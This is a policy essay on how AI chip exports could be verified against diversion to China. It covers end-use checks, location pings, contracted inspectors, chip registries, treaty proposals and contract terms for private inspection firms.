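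The UN's inspectors in Iraq had a similar difficulty with goods they cleared on paper, but they at least worked for an organisation outside the sale, whereas compliance staff work for the seller. Compliance staff may be diligent, and prosecutors in this case describe them as victims, but they would find it awkward to challenge a co-founder who sat on their company's board.

In a separate case, prosecutors charged two US citizens and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying the would-be smugglers failed its checks and got no chips from it. This is some evidence that checking customers before a sale can work, but Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and we cannot infer from the attempts it catches how many it misses.

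EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia because they want to know whether officials mishandled it.

### End-use checks

Government officials also make their own visits, called end-use checks. They can visit before BIS grants a licence, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to confirm that the goods are at the location given in the licence and that the buyer is using them as promised.

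BIS has only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. As of 2025, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Other officials help, including agents who travel from the United States. BIS reported more than a thousand checks in each of fiscal years 2022 and 2023. These checks covered controlled exports of every kind, including aircraft parts and machine tools, so only some of them were for AI chips.

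Suppose a region has 200 data centres with controlled chips, and officials visit ten of them a year, chosen at random. Each site has a 5 percent chance of a visit in any year and about a 19 percent chance over four years, by which time its chips will be ageing. Officials would do better by concentrating on suspicious buyers, as customs services do with imports, but they would need good information to identify them.

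US officials also need the foreign government's permission to visit. In China they depend on the Ministry of Commerce to arrange visits, so the buyer has warning. In October 2022 BIS set deadlines to discourage delay. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start the process of listing the company as unverified. After another 60 days, BIS could begin moving it to the Entity List. Companies on that list need a licence to receive American goods, and BIS is likely to refuse it.

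This threat works only if companies expect BIS to carry it out. At the July hearing that AsiaOne covered, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The department had also reportedly held off on adding more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. More inspectors would not solve this problem. Saybolt's reports of oil smuggling from Iraq similarly achieved little when governments preferred to let the oil through.

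Another criticism at the hearing came from Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, who objected to guidance from May 2026 that, as he read it, let Chinese companies keep advanced Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. If Huizenga's reading is right, even an inspector who found a smuggled chip might not get it removed.

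### Chips in the right place with the wrong user

A Chinese company can train a model on a chip it does not possess by renting time on a server in another country. The chip may never leave the address on its licence, and an inspector who finds it there would have nothing to report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in its November 2026 rule, which requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Services that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

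To enforce this, BIS will need customer contracts, ownership records and evidence of who used the machines, because a visitor can count the 95 servers but cannot see who is using them. The rule requires data centres to investigate their own customers, so the government again relies on reports from companies that earn money from the activity they report on.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Officials will now see more sales before the chips leave, and BIS will have more buyers to check in Southeast Asia, where it has had few officers.

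### Checking a chip's location from a distance

One way to reduce the need for visits is to have the chip help prove where it is. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres of that computer and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be slow. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key that no other machine has. A dummy server would fail because it could not reply at all.

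In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could estimate a chip's location partly from such delays, and that it would offer the software first for its Blackwell chips. Customers can choose whether to install it. It can help an honest operator keep track of its equipment, but a buyer who intends to divert chips has no reason to install it.

A bill in Congress would remove that choice. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and its original text would require location verification on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorised place or user. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

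BIS has not made location checks a condition of its H200 policy. The January rule calls for the exporter to describe the buyer's physical security, and none of the four changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule requires a chip to report its location.

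## What a contracted inspector could certify about a compute shipment

Suppose two governments agree that 10,000 AI chips of one model may go to a named data centre, and a private firm has to confirm that this happened. At eight chips per server, the shipment is 1,250 servers, worth $375 million at an illustrative $300,000 each. The firm might have to certify that the chips arrived, that they are the declared model, that they are still there, and that no others came. One careful visit could support the statements about arrival and model. The other two need continuing access, and confirming that no other chips came also depends on records from outside the data centre.

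### "These chips arrived"

To certify arrival, the inspector needs a list of serial numbers, which should come from the manufacturer rather than the buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that inspectors can only confirm that the right chips are present if they have a record of which chips to expect. US export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not what it has on site today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, so the agreement would have to require them.

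At the server factory, someone would record the serial number of every server and of the eight chips inside it, then close the crates with numbered seals. At the data centre, the inspector would check the seals, match the serial numbers to the factory record and switch the machines on. Labels alone are not enough to show that a server is real. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the fake servers carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, look for tampered stickers and test whether the equipment works.

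If 63 of the 1,250 servers were dummies, an inspector who tested 60 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Testing all of them would be better and is practical. At ten minutes a server, five inspectors could finish in about a week.

The certificate would then be good evidence that the chips reached the building, but it would not show who controls the building or will use the chips.

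### "They are the declared model"

A performance test can show that a machine contains working chips of roughly the right speed. The inspector runs a known calculation, times it and checks how much memory the chips have. A buyer who had sold the real chips and installed weaker ones would fail the test, because the weaker chips could not finish the calculation in time.

However, if the exporter had shipped a more powerful chip than the agreement allowed, software could slow it down during the test, so the inspector would also need proof of the chip's identity. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a secret key that they can use to sign messages, and the manufacturer can confirm which chip a key belongs to. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing chips would protect this key against a capable government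 with physical access. Anyone who extracted the key could make another machine pass as that chip.

One possible remedy is to identify a chip by small physical differences that are hard to copy. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. But an inspector would need the method to work on thousands of chips, including ones that had aged or run hot since the first measurement.

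### "They are still there"

A certificate that chips are still at their site starts to go out of date when the inspector leaves. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if larger sites got more visits. If visits were proportional to the number of chips, a site with 10,000 chips would get one about every six weeks.

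Grunewald estimates that inspection would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005 percent of their purchase price. The hypothetical site's share would be $25,000 a year, or roughly $3,000 a visit. Grunewald calls the estimate an upper bound, but $3,000 looks low for a team that has to fly in, so the firm would probably need local staff. Even at ten times the estimate, inspection would cost only about 0.05 percent of the chips' purchase price a year.

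Location signals could fill the gaps between visits. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a comparison of five kinds of location check. Only physical inspections and timed replies from the chips, or "pings", met the researchers' standards for being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

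Inspectors would still need to visit, because a ping cannot show which building a chip is in and provides little information about chips that are switched off in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that stops responding may have broken down or been smuggled, so the contract should require an inspector to visit after a set period without a response, perhaps seven days.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the location-tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

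Researchers disagree about another method, in which the inspector picks serial numbers at random and the buyer must send in those chips at short notice. If the buyer had diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for twenty would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate such requests as highly effective. Feldgoise and his colleagues found that mail-in inspections, which seem to be much the same method, were not secure enough. A request would be most useful when the buyer had too little time to retrieve a diverted chip.

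### "No others came"

At the named data centre, an inspector could come reasonably close to certifying that no other chips had arrived. Scher and Thiergart propose jointly monitored entrances, as in nuclear arms control, and cameras inside the halls. With these, the inspector could state that no other AI servers had come through the monitored doors between two dates.

But a buyer who wanted extra chips would probably send them somewhere else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A secret site as large as the declared one would therefore be near the limit of detection. The buyer could also split the same number of chips between several ordinary-looking buildings.

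To say anything about those buildings, the inspector would have to start from the factories and work forwards:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips verified on site − chips in transit or storage − chips destroyed

This is possible in principle because few companies make advanced chips, but present records don't identify the owners of many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. Many of the rest probably belong to legitimate smaller firms, but an inspector could not rule out that some had gone to the buyer.

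If a manufacturer makes a million chips and its figure for scrapped ones is wrong by 1 percent of output, the error is 10,000 chips, as many as the entire agreed shipment. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could also combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones to exceed a limit on computing power without the regulator noticing.

An honest inspector should therefore refuse to sign "no others came" as it stands, and sign only the narrower statement about the monitored doors.

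### Why coverage matters most

For a government trying to stop diversion, the overall result depends on two numbers:

share of diverted chips caught = share passing through inspected channels × share caught by inspection

If a fifth of diverted chips pass through inspected channels and inspection catches 99 percent of those, it catches 19.8 percent of all diverted chips. These figures, like those in the table, are illustrative.

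| Diverted chips passing through inspected channels | Caught by inspection there | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 14% |
| 20% | 99% | 19.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 60% | 70% | 42% |

A perfect inspector would catch almost no more than a very good one, while a fairly careless inspector who saw three times as much of the traffic would catch twice as much as either. The UN also had a coverage problem at Iraq's land crossings, where most of its uncertainty came from trucks that didn't stop for inspection.

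An inspector could correctly count every chip at a company's sites without learning that the company had imported more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre operator, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector would have to compare the site count with import records to find the gap of about 50,000. Some of those chips may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none went to China.

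Inspection could cover chips much better than it covered goods entering Iraq. Epoch AI lists about 157,000 chips in alleged diversions, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for roughly 130,000 of them. In both cases, a company outside China bought large quantities through ordinary suppliers, so a rule requiring inspection of big purchases would have applied. But the list may overrepresent large schemes, which are easier for prosecutors and reporters to find. Epoch AI guesses that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion has been detected, with a central estimate of 25 percent. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Smugglers could also respond to inspection by placing smaller orders, as importers in the Philippines did.

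### What researchers propose

Most researchers who have worked on verifying international AI agreements want a registry of chips. Scher and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have owners register each chip and its location with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens this to governments' accounts of nuclear material and considers a registry feasible in the near term. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, and six would track production. Only three would inspect the factories, which is a weakness because a registry cannot list chips that a factory never reported.

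Seven of the eight also call for on-site inspectors, but give them different tasks. Scher and Thiergart's low-technology plan comes closest to the certificates described here. Inspectors would visit declared data centres and look for a random sample of the expected chips, with continuous camera monitoring if visits were too infrequent. MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further. It provides for continuous verification of how chips are used. If that gives too little assurance, the chips must stay switched off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they are off.

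*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between checking declared computing and finding undeclared computing, and describes six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. These human sources would be particularly useful for checking the claim that no other chips came, since a warehouse worker might know about a delivery that no inspector saw. The technical layers need much more research before they could resist a determined government.

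*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, only this proposal and Scher and Thiergart's include all of the following: a chip registry, production tracking, factory inspections and "challenge inspections", which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues also argue that research and policy work now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

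This work on treaties hardly mentions commercial inspectors. Scher and Thiergart write of international inspectors, MIRI's draft assigns inspection to a treaty body, and none of RAND's six layers is a hired inspection firm. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of policies has no category for such firms either.

In research on export controls, Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes that importers of certain goods hire for-profit auditors accredited by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The candidates include the big accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS, which Indonesia hired in 1985, and Bureau Veritas, which lost the Iraq contract to Lloyd's. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise a firm that failed to follow it. No such accreditation system exists yet. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for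 AI Governance* describes a workshop on a related idea, the "independent verification organisation", which concerns AI governance more generally.

### Terms for the contract

Under Grunewald's plan, the importer chooses and hires the auditor. BIS's power to withdraw accreditation would discourage blatant fraud, but a similar threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. A safer design would have the regulator assign a firm at random from an accredited pool and pay it from a levy on exports. The firm should earn the same fee whether it certifies the shipment or refuses to.

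**Family and business ties.** Cotecna had employed Kojo Annan, the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, and kept paying him for years after it won the Iraq contract. The Volcker committee found no evidence that his father had influenced the award, but the undisclosed payments badly damaged trust in it. A rule about shareholdings, like the one for laboratories that test H200s, would not have caught these payments. Personal ties between buyer and seller can matter too. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, reports that Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, had acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The reported relationship is a reason to want someone other than Nvidia to count Megaspeed's servers, though it is not evidence that anyone falsified Nvidia's count.

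The contract should require the firm, its directors and its inspectors to disclose relatives' jobs and any other work for the parties. The regulator should check these disclosures. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes the same point about end-use certificates, which someone else must corroborate because they are statements by the people under suspicion.

Inspectors should be able to withhold a certificate if the operator keeps them out of a room or refuses to switch on a machine. Their report should go to the regulator the same day, before anyone at the firm can change it. If a manager or official later overrules the inspector, as Ventham said happened to him at Zakho, that person should have to sign the decision.

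**Undeclared goods.** Unlike the UN's inspectors, a chip inspector should have to report any AI hardware that is not on the list, and any part of the site that remained closed to inspection. The seller should get a copy. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US law Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid information. A seller that had received the inspector's report would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

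An inspection firm earning $25,000 a year from a site could not sensibly guarantee $375 million of chips. It should be liable for failures in its own work, such as skipping a count or ignoring a broken seal, but not for a theft the week after a proper visit. The contract could cap damages for honest mistakes at several years' fees, with no cap for fraud. The parties should agree on these terms before any inspector travels, which Cotecna and the UN failed to do.

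As an audit, a second firm should repeat perhaps one visit in ten, unannounced and within two weeks of the first, and compare the serial numbers it records with those in the original report. Door records and photographs taken on site would help show that the inspectors had been there.

Inspectors must be free to leave a dangerous place, as Lloyd's did in 1998. The contract should name a reserve firm, require as much notice as safety allows, and keep cameras and location checks running while inspectors are away. Moving all 1,250 servers would take dozens of truckloads, but a smuggler could remove a hundred in just a few. Inspectors who return after a gap should repeat the full count instead of resuming with a sample.

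### Whether payment could depend on a certificate

The UN's escrow account made suppliers depend on the inspectors to get paid. An ordinary chip sale has no equivalent. The buyer pays the seller directly, and a buyer that plans to divert the chips will pay without an inspector's signature.

Governments could require a similar arrangement as a condition of the export licence. A bank might hold back 10 percent of the price, or $37.5 million, until the inspector certified arrival, which would give the seller a strong reason to get the chips to the right address. But the certificate would no longer constrain anyone once the bank released the money, and most of the risk of diversion comes after that.

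A deposit from the buyer, refundable after several years of successful checks, would last longer but would have to be very large. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At the lower figure, a buyer who resold the entire shipment would gain $187.5 million before expenses. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting the resale, the deposit would have to exceed about $197 million, more than half the price of the chips, to make diversion unprofitable without any other penalty. Fear of prosecution would reduce the amount needed, but few honest buyers would tie up even a quarter of the price.

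Withholding future supply is probably a better way to deter diversion. The exporting government could license five batches of 2,000 chips and release each batch only after inspectors had verified the chips already delivered. A buyer who diverted 500 chips from the first batch would risk losing the 8,000 not yet delivered. The threat weakens with each delivery and disappears after the last, unless the buyer expects to need newer chips, as most AI companies do.

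Scher and Thiergart discuss a more direct method called offline licensing. A chip would stop working after a set time or amount of computing unless a regulator renewed its licence. If renewal depended on a valid certificate, the inspector would control the use of the chips rather than the payment for them. This would require chips that resist tampering, and Scher and Thiergart expected new secure designs to take at least two years. Offline licensing would also let whoever issued the licences shut down a foreign data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve this kind of enforcement.

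None of these levers would work on a buyer who got all its chips from smugglers. That buyer would have no licence to lose.

### Private firms or a public inspectorate

Private firms have a clear advantage in capacity. Grunewald reports that BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year, but ten million chips abroad would need 8,400 visits a year at the inspection rate Grunewald recommends. International inspection companies already have offices and staff in many countries and could hire engineers faster than a government department. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need only six to fourteen people to run the auditing programme.

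A public inspectorate could have more authority than a contracted one, because governments can agree by treaty to admit inspectors to sites they have not declared, and a contract with a data centre cannot grant that access. A treaty could give a private firm the same right of entry, but governments would probably hesitate to let a company decide which of their buildings to search.

Secrecy is a problem for both private inspectors and foreign officials. A data centre may hold AI models worth far more than its servers, and its owner will worry that a private inspector also works for a competitor. A host government may suspect that foreign officials are spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters.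 An inspector who only counts and tests servers need not see the owner's models or code, so the risk is manageable for the certificates discussed here. But governments would share intelligence about hidden sites more readily with their own officials than with a contractor.

Commercial dependence is harder to remove. Even if a regulator assigns and pays the inspection firm, the firm may want to sell accounting services or safety inspections to the data centre's owner. The regulator could ban such work for a few years, though this would shrink the pool of qualified firms.

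Public inspectors don't face that temptation, but they can still do poor work. The US Commerce Department's inspector general, Commerce OIG (2026), found that BIS did not consistently review completed checks on shipped goods on time or use them effectively to hold potential violators accountable. BIS accepted both of its recommendations. A separate Commerce OIG (2026) audit of end-use checks made six more, and BIS accepted four. If BIS already struggles to act on the checks it has, it could also fail to act on thousands of reports from private auditors.

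The best arrangement is probably a mix of private firms and a public body. The firms could count and test declared chips, which is repetitive work that a second firm can easily check. The public body should choose the firms, keep the registry, investigate missing chips and search for undeclared sites. It would need enough staff of its own to follow up on the firms' reports, and the authority to stop the next shipment.
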